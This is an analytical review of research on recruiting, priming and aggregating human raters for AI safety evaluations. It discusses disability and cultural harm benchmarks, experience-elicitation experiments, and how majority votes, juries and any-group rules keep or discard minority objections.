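Only one of two qualified raters may notice a harm of this kind, and someone then has to settle the disagreement. In DisaBench, a fifth rater with experience of red teaming but not of disability settled the 143 disputed responses and judged 86 of them (60%) safe. Kim and colleagues conclude that this rater flagged fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category, but they publish no figures for the comparison. Exactly one of the original two raters had flagged each disputed response, so the fifth rater could hardly have flagged more of these responses than the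 pair did together.

After these decisions, 23.6% of responses counted as harmful. If one flag had been enough, the figure would have been 40%. Some of the extra flags may have been mistakes, so the higher figure isn't necessarily better.

### Turning experience into a checklist

More specific categories may make subtle harms easier to agree on. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) wrote six such categories for images of people who are blind or have low vision, and six for images of people with dwarfism. Researchers with expertise in disability and long-standing ties to each community tested several image generators and described the recurring failures. Two disability organisations then checked and refined the definitions. Images of blind people fail if, for example, they show mechanical eyes, unsuitable eye coverings such as blindfolds, or a walking stick used wrongly.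 Images of people with dwarfism fail if, for example, they show adults as childlike, turn people into fantasy characters or give beards to women or children.

Some of these categories match what DIVE's raters wrote in the comment box. The list for blind people includes distorted anatomy, and the list for dwarfism includes images that leave out people with dwarfism. If someone asks for a picture of a woman with dwarfism at work and keeps getting women of average height, the mismatch between prompt and image is itself the harm, though a developer might treat it, like distorted anatomy, as an ordinary image error.

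Xu and colleagues generated 1,200 images for each community from everyday prompts that its members had written. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 classified all of the images as safe. Five experts labelled the images, to spare community members from having to look at offensive ones. The experts found that 32.2% of the images for blind people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism broke at least one of the new rules, which the communities' organisations had approved. Xu and colleagues describe these as images that disability communities consider harmful, but the figures show how often images broke the rules, which may differ from how often members would have objected.

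In a trial with 100 images, the experts agreed well, with a κ of 0.65 for images of blind people and 0.97 for images of people with dwarfism. A beard on a woman is easy to spot once somebody has explained why it matters, but condescension in a paragraph of advice is harder to identify, which may be why DisaBench's raters did much worse on pity. When a harm is visible and specific, raters from outside a community can learn some of what its members know from a written rule. However, these experts knew the communities well, and some may have helped write the rules, so ordinary raters might agree less.

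The wording of the task made a large difference when Xu and colleagues gave the same rules to AI models. On the images for people with dwarfism, GPT-4o achieved an F1 of 0.19 when asked for one overall verdict on each image and 0.78 when asked a separate yes-or-no question about each possible problem. GPT-5 scored zero with the overall question and also improved greatly with separate ones. The models could evidently detect many of the problems but missed them when asked only for an overall verdict.

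People may not behave the same way, but this would be easy to test by having half of a panel give one overall verdict on each image and the other half answer a question about each harm. The likely drawback of a long checklist is that raters stop looking for anything that isn't on it. A checklist can also go out of date, because new image generators make new mistakes.

### Local items and local categories

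In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), Parrish, Shinde and colleagues had local teams supply both the items and the explanations of what was wrong with them. Teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan produced 6,448 prompts, including translations. Each prompt pairs a short text with a picture, and the problem appears only when the two are combined. For example, a user asks "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so the gift breaks a taboo.

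Fewer than 1% of these combinations of text and picture appear in more than one country's set. One country's items are therefore unlikely to cover the concerns of the others, though separate teams with the same concern would also seldom choose the same picture.

Raters judged separately whether each response was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate. A response that recommends giving someone a clock is safe, but it is inappropriate in cultures where that gift causes offence. If the form had asked only about safety, a rater could have objected to this response only by marking it unsafe.

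The second question, about cultural appropriateness, seems to add a good deal. Parrish and colleagues used an automated judge to score three models in 14 combinations of country and language. In all 42 cases, the model did worse on cultural appropriateness than on safety. The teams wrote the items to bring out cultural mistakes, so the results don't show how common such mistakes are in everyday use. The judge is also unreliable. For models that seldom fail, it missed 61% to 68% of the violations that human raters found, and Parrish and colleagues call the scores preliminary.

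The project's list of reasons for finding something inappropriate also grew. The researchers started with two categories, religious insensitivity and insensitivity to customs and traditions. A language model sorted people's written explanations into these categories and marked those that didn't fit as "Other". The researchers looked for recurring themes in "Other", added new categories and repeated the process until fewer than 50 explanations remained there.

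The final list had nine named categories, seven of them additions: local law, discrimination against groups, words that are offensive in one language but not another, national sovereignty, tensions between communities, stereotyping, and local dangers to health. The number of additions overstates how many values a developer would have missed, because a general benchmark such as AILuminate already covers hate and nonviolent crimes. Sovereignty, tensions between communities and the double meanings of words are more likely to be missing from a general list.

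This procedure favours concerns that many people share. If three contributors explain that a gift would shame an elderly parent, their explanations could stay in "Other" permanently, because the process can stop with 49 explanations unsorted. The language model could also put them under customs and traditions, a category broad enough to hide almost any new concern.

Having local people write the questions doesn't remove the need for varied raters either. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that their raters in Singapore were Malay and Tamil and included no Chinese Singaporeans, the country's largest ethnic group. If the question about the clock had come from Singapore, nobody from the community whose taboo it breaks would have judged the answer.

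## Whether raters bring their relevant experience to mind

A Chinese rater in Singapore would probably have noticed the problem with giving someone a clock, because the picture would have reminded her of the taboo. Many items contain no such reminder. A rater whose family once faced harassment over their religion may read a mild post about protecting local traditions, apply the definition of hate speech in her instructions, and pass the post without thinking of that harassment. In that case, recruiting her for her experience has made no difference.

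### Goals that people forget to list

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how much people leave out when they describe what matters to them. They asked business students to write down every goal relevant to choosing an MBA programme. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible goals, ticked those that mattered to them and marked which of these they had already written down. The ticked goals they left unmarked were ones they recognised as their own but had omitted.

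In the first study, 62 students listed an average of only 6.0 of the 13.6 goals they later ticked. In the second, 70 executive students listed 6.6 of 14.3. For the third, Bond and colleagues recruited students who were looking for a summer internship and gave them a week to think about their goals, with a reminder halfway through. The 28 who finished still listed only 6.8 of the 14.8 goals they later ticked.

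The omitted goals mattered to the students. In the second study, 35% of students had left out the goal they later ranked first. In the third, students rated the importance of the omitted goals at 6.8 out of 9, compared with 7.4 for the goals they had listed.

A long list may tempt people to tick extra goals to look thorough, and two features of the studies help check this. In the second study, students ranked their goals a week later, when they would have partly forgotten which ones they had thought of themselves. In the third, the researchers added a goal that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It received only 2.9 out of 9, so the students evidently weren't rating everything highly. But the mentoring goal appeared only at the rating stage, so its low rating doesn't show whether students had ticked the master list too freely.

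An item can remind a rater of a value, whereas these students started from a blank page. Omission rates above 50% are therefore probably too high an estimate for rating tasks. But raters have much less time, and the outcome doesn't affect their careers.

When raters forget relevant experience, as when they leave the comment box blank, the panel is most likely to lose values that few of its members hold, including the value that a developer recruited someone to contribute. The panel can lose even a value that every rater holds if the instructions direct everyone's attention to blood, because all the raters may forget the same things.

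Bond and colleagues also describe a real group of 12 executives at the software company Seagate. Keeney interviewed each of them for about an hour, asked about subjects they had neglected, such as customers and society, and sent them written lists to correct. Together they named 39 specific goals, but the average executive named only 14 (36%), and just one named more than half. Only one of the 12 mentioned being a good corporate citizen. Based on the published table, three executives picked at random would together have named about 28 of the 39 on average, so pooling recovers many of the goals that individuals leave out. The managers later agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. However, agreement in a company meeting is weaker evidence that each person shared every goal than if each had privately ticked the goals they held.

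### Prompts that recover omitted goals

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, consider two reasons for the omissions. People may think too narrowly, listing several goals of one kind and none of another, or too shallowly, stopping too soon. When the researchers asked students why they had missed goals for choosing a poster, 49% of the usable answers described narrow thinking and 36% described a lack of thought.

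Their other evidence for narrow thinking is weaker than it looks. They sorted the goals from the earlier studies into four kinds and ranked the kinds for each student by how many of each the student had listed. In the first study, students had listed on average 2.60 goals from their top kind, compared with 1.84 under an even spread, and 0.58 from their bottom kind, compared with 1.36. But chance alone can produce gaps this large, because some kind will come out on top by luck. If a student has 12 goals, three of each kind, and lists six at random, the top kind will average 2.4 and the bottom kind 0.6, even though the expected number for any given kind is 1.5.

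The experiments with prompts are more useful. In the largest, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 goals for an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. The simplest was to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their important goals on the first attempt and that most can find more.

| Second request | Goals added on average |
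|---|---|
| Review the list, no warning | 0.55 |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

The warning made the biggest difference. Only 20% of students added any goals without the warning, compared with 88% of those who received it but no target. Categories brought no reliable further gain. Students rated the added goals about as important as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so the higher targets don't seem to have made them pad their lists. But some additions may have repeated earlier goals in new words. In a smaller experiment, 20 doctoral students added an average of 4.5 goals for choosing a dissertation topic, but these accounted for only 2.9 new entries on the master list.

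Examples were less helpful. In another experiment with 158 students, some saw four sample goals at the top of the page, all about the reputation or quality of a business school. They later recognised an average of 10.8 goals they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The samples seem to have kept their attention on similar goals. Instructions for raters often contain examples too. Three pictures of stab wounds might clarify what counts as violence and also make humiliation harder to think of, though Bond and colleagues did not test this with raters.

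For groups, they recommend that members write their own lists first, try to double them, and only then take turns sharing goals with the group, because hearing other people's ideas can draw attention away from one's own. A panel could apply this by listing possible harms before it sees the developer's categories. A language model could suggest more entries afterwards, but Simon and Siebert found that such models' lists of goals often omit important ones, even when most of the entries are sound. A numerical target could tempt raters to invent harms, so somebody would have to check what they added.

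### A conversation before rating

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether a short conversation about a rater's own life changes how that person rates. The procedure is called AXLE (Axis-guided eXperience ELicitation). The 104 raters lived in the United States or Canada, and each judged ten of 30 short posts about immigration, religion or gender.

The researchers generated the posts to sound like ordinary opinions while echoing the language of people hostile to some group. One example is "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Raters scored each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), chose which group it targeted, and explained their judgment in at least 50 words. They also scored how relevant the post felt to their identity or experience.

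Sixty of the raters first went through these steps.

1. They described their connection to the topic and read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants.
2. A chatbot asked them a few questions about their own lives, steering towards matters such as upbringing, language, work, race, gender and disability.
3. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which they could reopen while rating.

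The other 44 started with the posts and described their connection to the topic afterwards. According to their recruitment profiles, half the raters in each group had direct experience of the topic. When the topic was immigration, for example, half had migrated and half still lived in their country of birth.

Raters who had the conversation gave higher harm ratings on average than those who didn't (3.12 versus 2.78, p = .029). When one rater from each group is picked at random, the one who had the conversation has the higher average 25 percentage points more often than the other rater does. Raters who had the conversation also found the posts more relevant to their own lives (an average of 3.35 versus 2.94, p = .041). They answered that a post targeted no one in 9.3% of responses, compared with 15.0% in the other group. That suggests they noticed something they would otherwise have missed,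 but the difference wasn't significant when each rater counted only once (p = .38).

To measure how widely the harm scores varied, Munir and colleagues used entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same score and rises to 2.32 bits when all five scores are equally common. If p_k is the share of raters who give score k, then

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k.

Average entropy per post rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that like κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, fell from 0.111 to 0.066. On the immigration posts, which more than half the raters judged, α rose slightly from 0.082 to 0.096, but it fell on the other two topics, which each had 12 raters in each group.

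The written explanations show more directly what raters had in mind. In a sample of explanations from 24 people, the share that drew on a rater's own experience, group or knowledge of how such language circulates rose from 21% without the conversation to 51% with it. The share that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Raters without the experience used in recruitment often drew on other parts of their lives. On the gender posts, for example, some mentioned class or the region where they grew up.

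This is good evidence that the conversation changed how people justified their scores, but those justifications may not reflect how they chose the scores. Two of the 12 sampled raters who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Leaving these two out would hardly change the 51%, but their habit suggests that a rater can mention her background without using it.

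### Recruiting for experience and activating it

Recruiting people with direct experience made the posts feel more relevant to them but did not significantly change their harm ratings (p = .61). Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's social position behaves like a state that an interface can activate rather than a fixed attribute, although their averages make that contrast less clear.

| Recruited for direct experience | Harm without conversation | Harm with conversation |
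|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| No | 2.68 | 3.08 |

Without the conversation, raters with direct experience scored the posts 0.20 higher than the others did. Across both conditions, the difference was 0.13. Based on how much raters seem to have varied, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.13 difference is about −0.2 to 0.4. That range includes both zero and 0.34, the effect of the conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiting raters with direct experience matters less than getting raters to bring their experience to mind.

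The conversation raised harm ratings more for people without direct experience (by 0.40) than for people with it (by 0.28). Munir and colleagues tested each rise separately but report no test of the difference between them. With so few raters, a gap of 0.12 could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the raters were complying

After several questions about their own lives, raters could guess that the researchers expected personal experience to matter, and might then give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Munir and colleagues accept that the rise in harm ratings fits this explanation as well as it fits their own. Their main evidence against it is the entropy. They argue that raters would have agreed more if the procedure had simply pushed them towards one reading.

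That argument works only if everyone complies to the same degree. Suppose six raters give a post a 1 and six give it a 2, so that entropy is 1 bit. If half of each group then add two points to please the researchers, three raters give each score from 1 to 4, and entropy doubles to 2 bits. The average rises and agreement falls, although nobody has remembered any relevant experience. Raters may instead have concluded from questions about their lives that the researchers wanted personal answers, and raters who all try to be personal will give more varied scores. Higher entropy therefore doesn't rule out either kind of compliance.

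The gender posts are the best evidence against the idea that raters simply try to please by being strict. The posts' average harm rating barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so some raters must have become stricter and others more lenient. But there were only six of these posts, with 12 raters in each group, and the result could also be explained by raters trying to be personal.

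The entropy comparison also has statistical weaknesses. Entropy tends to be underestimated in small groups, and each immigration post had 36 raters with the conversation but only 20 without. A standard correction would reduce the overall difference of 0.17 bits by only about 0.02. A more serious problem is that the significance test (p = .011) treats the 30 posts as independent, although the same people rated all ten posts on a topic, so one erratic rater among 12 could raise the entropy of all ten.

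Alternatively, raters may have responded to the stories instead of their own memories. In the religion story, a bakery faces hostile reviews and a boycott after celebrating a minority holiday, and harm ratings rose the most for the posts about religion, from 2.53 to 3.33. The gender story includes complaints from both sides, and harm ratings for the gender posts did not rise. Harm ratings for the immigration posts rose by about 0.3, judging by the published averages, but raters found these posts hardly more relevant to their own lives (3.36 versus 3.26). If personal memories had produced the higher harm ratings, relevance ratings should have risen more closely with them.

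The accounts also did not always match what raters had told the chatbot. Munir and colleagues compared 12 accounts with the conversations behind them and found that five included something the conversation did not support. In half the conversations, raters gave mostly short, general answers, which left the model with little detail to use. Some raters may therefore have judged the posts while looking at an account of their lives that the model had partly made up.

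These findings come from a small and uneven sample. The immigration raters, over half of the total, also served as a pilot for the chatbot's rules. Munir and colleagues did not correct their secondary tests for the number of comparisons. Even the two main results (p = .029 and p = .041) would not be significant if the researchers halved the usual threshold to account for testing both. They designed the posts to divide readers with different experience, so they treat their estimates as an upper limit on the effect for ordinary content.

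A stronger experiment would give the control group the same story and an equally long conversation about something unrelated, such as their journey to work. It could also include plainly harmless posts, which would serve the same purpose as the mentoring goal in the internship study. If ratings rose on those too, raters would probably be complying or becoming stricter in general. Holding the conversation a week before the rating would make the study's aim less obvious, though it might weaken any real effect.

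The researchers should also count the different harms each group names. Munir and colleagues recorded where raters' reasons came from, such as personal experience or literal wording, but not which values they raised. A rater who scores a post higher after thinking about her childhood may have noticed a new kind of harm, which would increase dimension coverage, or may just feel more strongly about one everyone had seen, which would not.

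### Reflecting on a judgment while making it

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) ask raters to reflect during the task, a practice they call reflexive annotating. Thirty crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlighted the passages that mattered, and explained which parts of their identity had shaped their view. Five later gave interviews.

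One Black woman rated the job advertisement "very fair". When she went back over it, she saw that it required native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. She had thought about her own ethnicity minutes earlier without noticing this. A specific question about the text seems to have helped her more than general reflection on identity, but a careful second reading might have been enough. The study had no control group, and Arzberger and colleagues don't report how many workers changed their minds.

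The same woman objected that the skincare advertisement could make people on low incomes feel excluded, but she attached only her gender to the comment, even though the form also offered class and socio-economic background. The opening exercise had mentioned only ethnicity, gender and ability, so it may have made those easier to think of, much as the sample goals did for the business students. Developers who record only the labels would classify her objection under gender, though it was about income.

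Reflection was also hard on some raters, who returned to painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages. Others wrote almost nothing, and one worker's entire reflection was the word "Women". The task took an average of 32 minutes for just two texts.

AXLE added about 11 minutes of non-rating time per person. Munir and colleagues suggest keeping each rater's account for later tasks, which would spread that time over hundreds of items. However, 44% of the sampled explanations had no detectable connection to the account, even though the rater had approved it in the same session. In those cases, raters drew on their own position only slightly more often than people who had skipped the conversation. A months-old account might have even less influence.

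### Social position and standpoint

Both experiments draw on feminist philosophy, particularly ideas associated with standpoint theory. According to this theory, people in subordinate positions can come to understand things about society that those above them easily miss. A hotel cleaner, for example, sees how guests treat staff when no manager is present. But Donna Haraway warned in a 1988 essay on situated knowledge that seeing from below takes skill and that such views are as open to criticism as any other. Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie likewise hold that nobody acquires a standpoint automatically. The cleaner's job gives her the opportunity to recognise a pattern in how guests treat staff, but she may put each insult down to one rude guest until she talks to her colleagues.

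If that is right, a developer should expect less from people recruited only for their social position than from people who have also thought about that position. The finding that recruitment alone did not change harm ratings fits this prediction, but the support is weak because the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. AXLE also tests a more modest idea than the philosophers' one, since a few questions from a chatbot can remind a rater of something she has experienced but can hardly give her a new understanding of why it happened. The DisaBench workshops, in which disabled people looked for failures and helped develop the categories, are closer to what standpoint theory describes.

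Standpoint theory also differs from AXLE on whether every reading deserves equal weight. Munir and colleagues count a wider spread of scores as a success, whoever produces it. Some of their raters gave a post a low score because they didn't know the kind of language it echoed. Those scores count as much in a panel's average as scores from raters who recognise the language. A standpoint theorist would say that the first group lacks relevant knowledge, and that the second may know something the rest of the panel needs to hear.

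Harding calls her answer strong objectivity. As Arzberger and colleagues explain it, people make their own position visible so that others can examine how it affects their judgment. On a panel, whoever settles the verdict would have to read the raters' explanations and weigh them along with the scores, whereas a majority vote counts only the scores.

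## How combining ratings keeps or loses what a few raters noticed

Suppose 30 raters, six from each of five groups, score a picture from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful). The picture ridicules a funeral custom of the first group. Five of that group's six raters give it a 4, as does one rater from another group, and the other 24 give it a 0. Only 20% of the panel objected, so the majority label is "safe", although 83% of one group found the picture harmful. The developer recruited raters who noticed the problem, but the final label is the same as if nobody had objected.

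### One picture under seven rules

Another rule can reverse the verdict without changing a single rating. In the table, an average score of 1 or more counts as unsafe.

| Rule | Verdict on the picture | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe (6 of 30 object) | The more common view | How many objected, who they were and how strongly they felt |
| Average score | Safe (0.8) | Some of the strength of feeling | Who objected, and whether they were few or many |
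| Separate verdict for each group | One unsafe, four safe | Each group's majority view | Disagreement inside groups |
| Unsafe if any group's majority objects | Unsafe | Every group's objection | Other groups' view that the picture is harmless |
| Jury of 12 with four seats for the first group | Unsafe (at least 1.0) | The views of the chosen jurors | The views of everyone else |
| Predicted view of the targeted group | Unsafe, if the prediction is right | The view of the people shown | The views of everyone else |
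| Full distribution | None | Every score, and who gave it if the data include that | Nothing, until somebody has to decide |

In a panel of 30 where everyone else scores 0, six scores of 4 and 24 scores of 1 both average 0.8, so the average can be the same whether a few people see serious harm or many feel mild distaste. Giving each of five rater groups its own verdict avoids this only if the developer reports all five verdicts. If the groups vote instead, a group that objects alone loses four to one. Separate verdicts also work only for groups that the developer thought to record. If the objectors share a religion and the data include only age and gender, they will be scattered across several groups.

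Knowing who objected makes the full distribution much more useful. If six objections were spread at random among these 30 raters, at least five would come from the same group only about once in 800 times. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the cluster of objections to this picture, although a developer who checks thousands of pictures will find a few such clusters by chance. Few published results include this detail. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates.

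A majority rule can also remove a whole kind of harm from the results. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method for anticipating harms from AI. Crowd workers and a language model read short scenarios and pick up to two harms from a list. The method keeps the harms that at least half of them picked, or the top-ranked ones if none reached half. With two picks each, no more than four harms can reach half. A harm that five of 30 raters picked will usually be dropped, even though the method is meant to find problems early. Listing every harm that anyone picked, with the number of people who picked it, would preserve more dimension coverage.

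*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as one of the main places where demographic discrimination occurs. That fits the example, but the vote would also have overruled six objectors from five different groups. Demographics explain so little of the variance between raters that many of the people whom majority votes overrule probably dissent as individuals, and protecting demographic groups won't help them.

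### Choosing whose ratings count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets developers decide openly whose judgment a toxicity filter should imitate. Its model predicts how each person in a large set of raters would score a new comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a 12-seat jury, for example by reserving four seats for Black women and two for conservative men. The system draws 100 juries of that make-up, averages the predicted scores within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

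In the example, all but one member of the first group objected. If the group has four seats, at least three go to people who gave the picture a 4, so the jury's average is at least 12/12 = 1. If the jurors voted yes or no instead, the group's four members would lose even if they all agreed. Reserved seats give a group more weight, but the other jurors can still outvote it.

The predictions still missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same score for everyone. Among the four ethnic groups compared, the average error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

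Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could use 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-White jurors in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. The juries changed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual. It isn't clear how much of this change came from diversity, because the jury system also used a different and more accurate model. Running it with a jury that matched the original raters would separate the two effects. The 13.6% is also not the share of extra harms caught, because decisions could change in either direction.

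Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the same tool to choose racist jurors. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people affected by its decisions can challenge it.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) leaves less to the developer's choice by using a model to predict which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. The model was 22% better at predicting the targeted group's combined rating than a baseline that ignored differences between individuals. This would preserve the objection to the funeral picture if the model identified the right group. It would help little with a chatbot reply that encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends, because the reply harms the user without targeting any group.

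Going by the targeted group's ratings can also mean flagging less. Only Black raters called one DIVE image safe, though its prompt contained a racial slur. Their ratings would clear the image, whereas a majority vote would flag it.

### The cost of counting any group's objection

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) models the rules that raters seem to follow when they call something unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that picked out items they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The paper proposes adding those rules to the majority's so that every group's objections count. Because a rule can make an item look less safe but never safer, adding a group's rules can create new flags but can't remove existing ones.

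Wrong flags therefore accumulate. If each of g groups wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, and their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless items that at least one group flags is

1 − 0.95^g.

If each group has a 5% chance of making a mistake on an item, independently of the others, the chance that at least one group makes a mistake is 22.6% for five groups and 78.5% for 30, the number of demographic combinations in DIVE. Real groups share many of their mistakes, which lowers the chance. If all the groups always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 5%.

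An error rate of 5% is realistic for small groups. If each rater wrongly flags 27% of harmless items, at least four of a group's six raters will flag the same item in 4.9% of cases. Requiring five objectors instead of four reduces that to 0.7%, and reduces the share of harmless items flagged by at least one of five groups from 22% to 3.3%. The funeral picture would still count as unsafe. But if 60% of a whole group object to something, the chance that enough of its six raters object falls from 54% to 23%. With more raters per group, a developer could reduce both kinds of error at once.

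Harmful outputs are often rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 10,000 chatbot replies include 100 harmful ones that only one of five groups notices. If the any-group rule catches all 100 but also flags 22.6% of the rest, it wrongly flags about 2,240 harmless replies, and fewer than one flag in 20 is correct. These false flags waste time if a reviewer checks them, and keep harmless replies from users if they go straight into a filter.

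Those users may often belong to the groups the rule is supposed to protect. If raters look hardest at content about their own group, they will make more of their mistakes on that content. A gay teenager who asks how to tell his parents, or a Muslim woman who asks about headscarf bans, could then get a refusal because the subject resembles something harmful.

### Reviewing what a few raters flagged

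A developer can have someone review one group's objection instead of treating it as final. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tried this with factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers rated the answers first, and GPT-5 separately searched them for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections of text. In nearly all of these, the first raters had disagreed or only GPT-5 had found a possible error.

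The first raters had unanimously reported an error in only six sections. Judged against the medical experts' decisions, an individual first rater caught only 21% of the errors, but 87% of the errors that first raters reported were real. Against the fact-checkers' decisions, the figures were 20% and 75%. So a lone objection was usually right, and a majority vote would often have discarded it. However, the reviewers read the objectors' comments, and some medical experts changed their minds afterwards, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have raised these figures.

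GPT-5's apparent performance also depended heavily on the choice of reference labels. When Cecil and Freedman used only the labels on which all first raters agreed, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real, compared with 90% when they used the reviewed labels. Part of that increase comes from the study's design, because the reviewers saw GPT-5's own suggestions but mostly did not see errors that everyone had missed. GPT-5 did worse on new runs whose suggestions nobody had reviewed.

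Review moves the problem of combining judgments from the raters to the reviewers. The medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the 834 sections. About 554 sections count as wrong if both kinds of reviewer must find an error, and about 779 if either is enough. When only one group found an error, it was the medical experts about twice as often as the fact-checkers, perhaps because some errors are hard to see without clinical experience.

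Evaluators could do something similar for values by pairing a reviewer from the group that objected with one from outside it and recording where they differ. DisaBench, by contrast, left its disputes to one person without experience of disability. However, medical reviewers can often look up the answer, which isn't possible when judging whether a joke about a funeral is degrading.

### When one group's harm is another's legitimate speech

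Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sermon on marriage, and it writes one arguing that only a man and a woman can marry. Most gay raters flag the sermon as demeaning, while most raters from a conservative church see an ordinary statement of their faith. Another user asks for an essay attacking that church's teaching, and the reactions reverse. A rule that blocks a text when any group objects would block both. So would a rule that follows the targeted group, because the sermon is about gay people and the essay is about church members. Under a majority vote, the outcome depends on how many people from each group the developer recruited.

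More raters would measure this conflict more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. The developer needs a reason to give one objection more weight, and the raters' explanations can help. A policy might prohibit threats and calls to deny people work or housing, whoever the target is, but allow criticism of beliefs and ways of life. The developer could test whether it applies the policy evenly by swapping the groups in each text. Even then, the policy isn't neutral, because some believers consider mockery of what they hold sacred a serious harm, and some gay people think sermons like this one encourage discrimination.

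Developers also have choices besides blocking or allowing a text. A chatbot could write the sermon for someone who asks but not volunteer its view to a user who wants help planning a wedding. This wouldn't satisfy everyone, but it would give both groups more of what they want than a single verdict on the text could.

Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, meaning its claim to fairness rests on how a decision is made rather than on the outcome. They also warn that companies could use juries to avoid responsibility for their policies. Publishing each group's verdict alongside the final decision would make it harder for a company to hide which groups it overruled.

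### What models learn from disputed labels

Aggregation also affects the models that developers train on the labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposed training a model to predict each rater's labels separately instead of only the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this approach on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half.

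The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned the majority labels. The second learned the share of votes for each label, so a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these to get its answer. The last column shows the models' average confidence when they were wrong about posts that some raters had called hateful and the rest had called offensive.

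| What the model learned | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Share of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each rater separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't recover what majority voting discards, and that developers should change how they collect labels. But they seem to measure accuracy as agreement with the majority label, so a model that gave the outvoted rater's label would count as wrong. By that standard, a randomly chosen original rater would be right on only 67% of two-to-one splits. The researchers acknowledge that averaging 106 outputs also lets the majority outvote the minority again.

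The confidence figures are more informative. The majority labels used to train the model didn't record that raters had disagreed, and the model gave fairly high confidence to its wrong answers on these disputed posts. A model with lower confidence on such posts could send them to people, provided its confidence stayed high on the easy ones.

It is less clear that majority voting hid any new kind of harm in HateXplain. In 43% of the disputed test posts, the raters were divided only between hateful and offensive. Raters also highlighted the words behind their choices, and in 58% of the pairs who disagreed about these posts, the words both raters marked made up more than half of all the words either marked. Overlap was no higher among pairs who agreed. Many raters therefore seem to have objected to the same words but differed about how serious they were, which is closer to a difference in strictness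 than to a missing dimension of values.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on combined and uncombined ratings. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's replies to prompts related to gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-reply pairs, and they gave different scores on a five-point scale in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven open models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new replies from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic).

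| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average rating | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority rating, ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues report that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and infer that disagreement carries useful information about safety. However, the dataset with every rating had three times as many labels as the majority dataset and about 20 times as many as the unanimous one, and the extra training data could explain much of the difference. A fairer test would repeat each majority label once for every rater who had judged that reply, so that both datasets had 5,475 labels.

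The average version did better than the majority version with the same number of labels, even though averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either. Averaging probably did better because three raters choosing among five options often have no majority. If they give scores of 1, 2 and 5, the majority version picks one at random, which may be why it did hardly better than using one rater. The average uses all three scores. This result is stronger evidence for using every rating than for keeping ratings separate.

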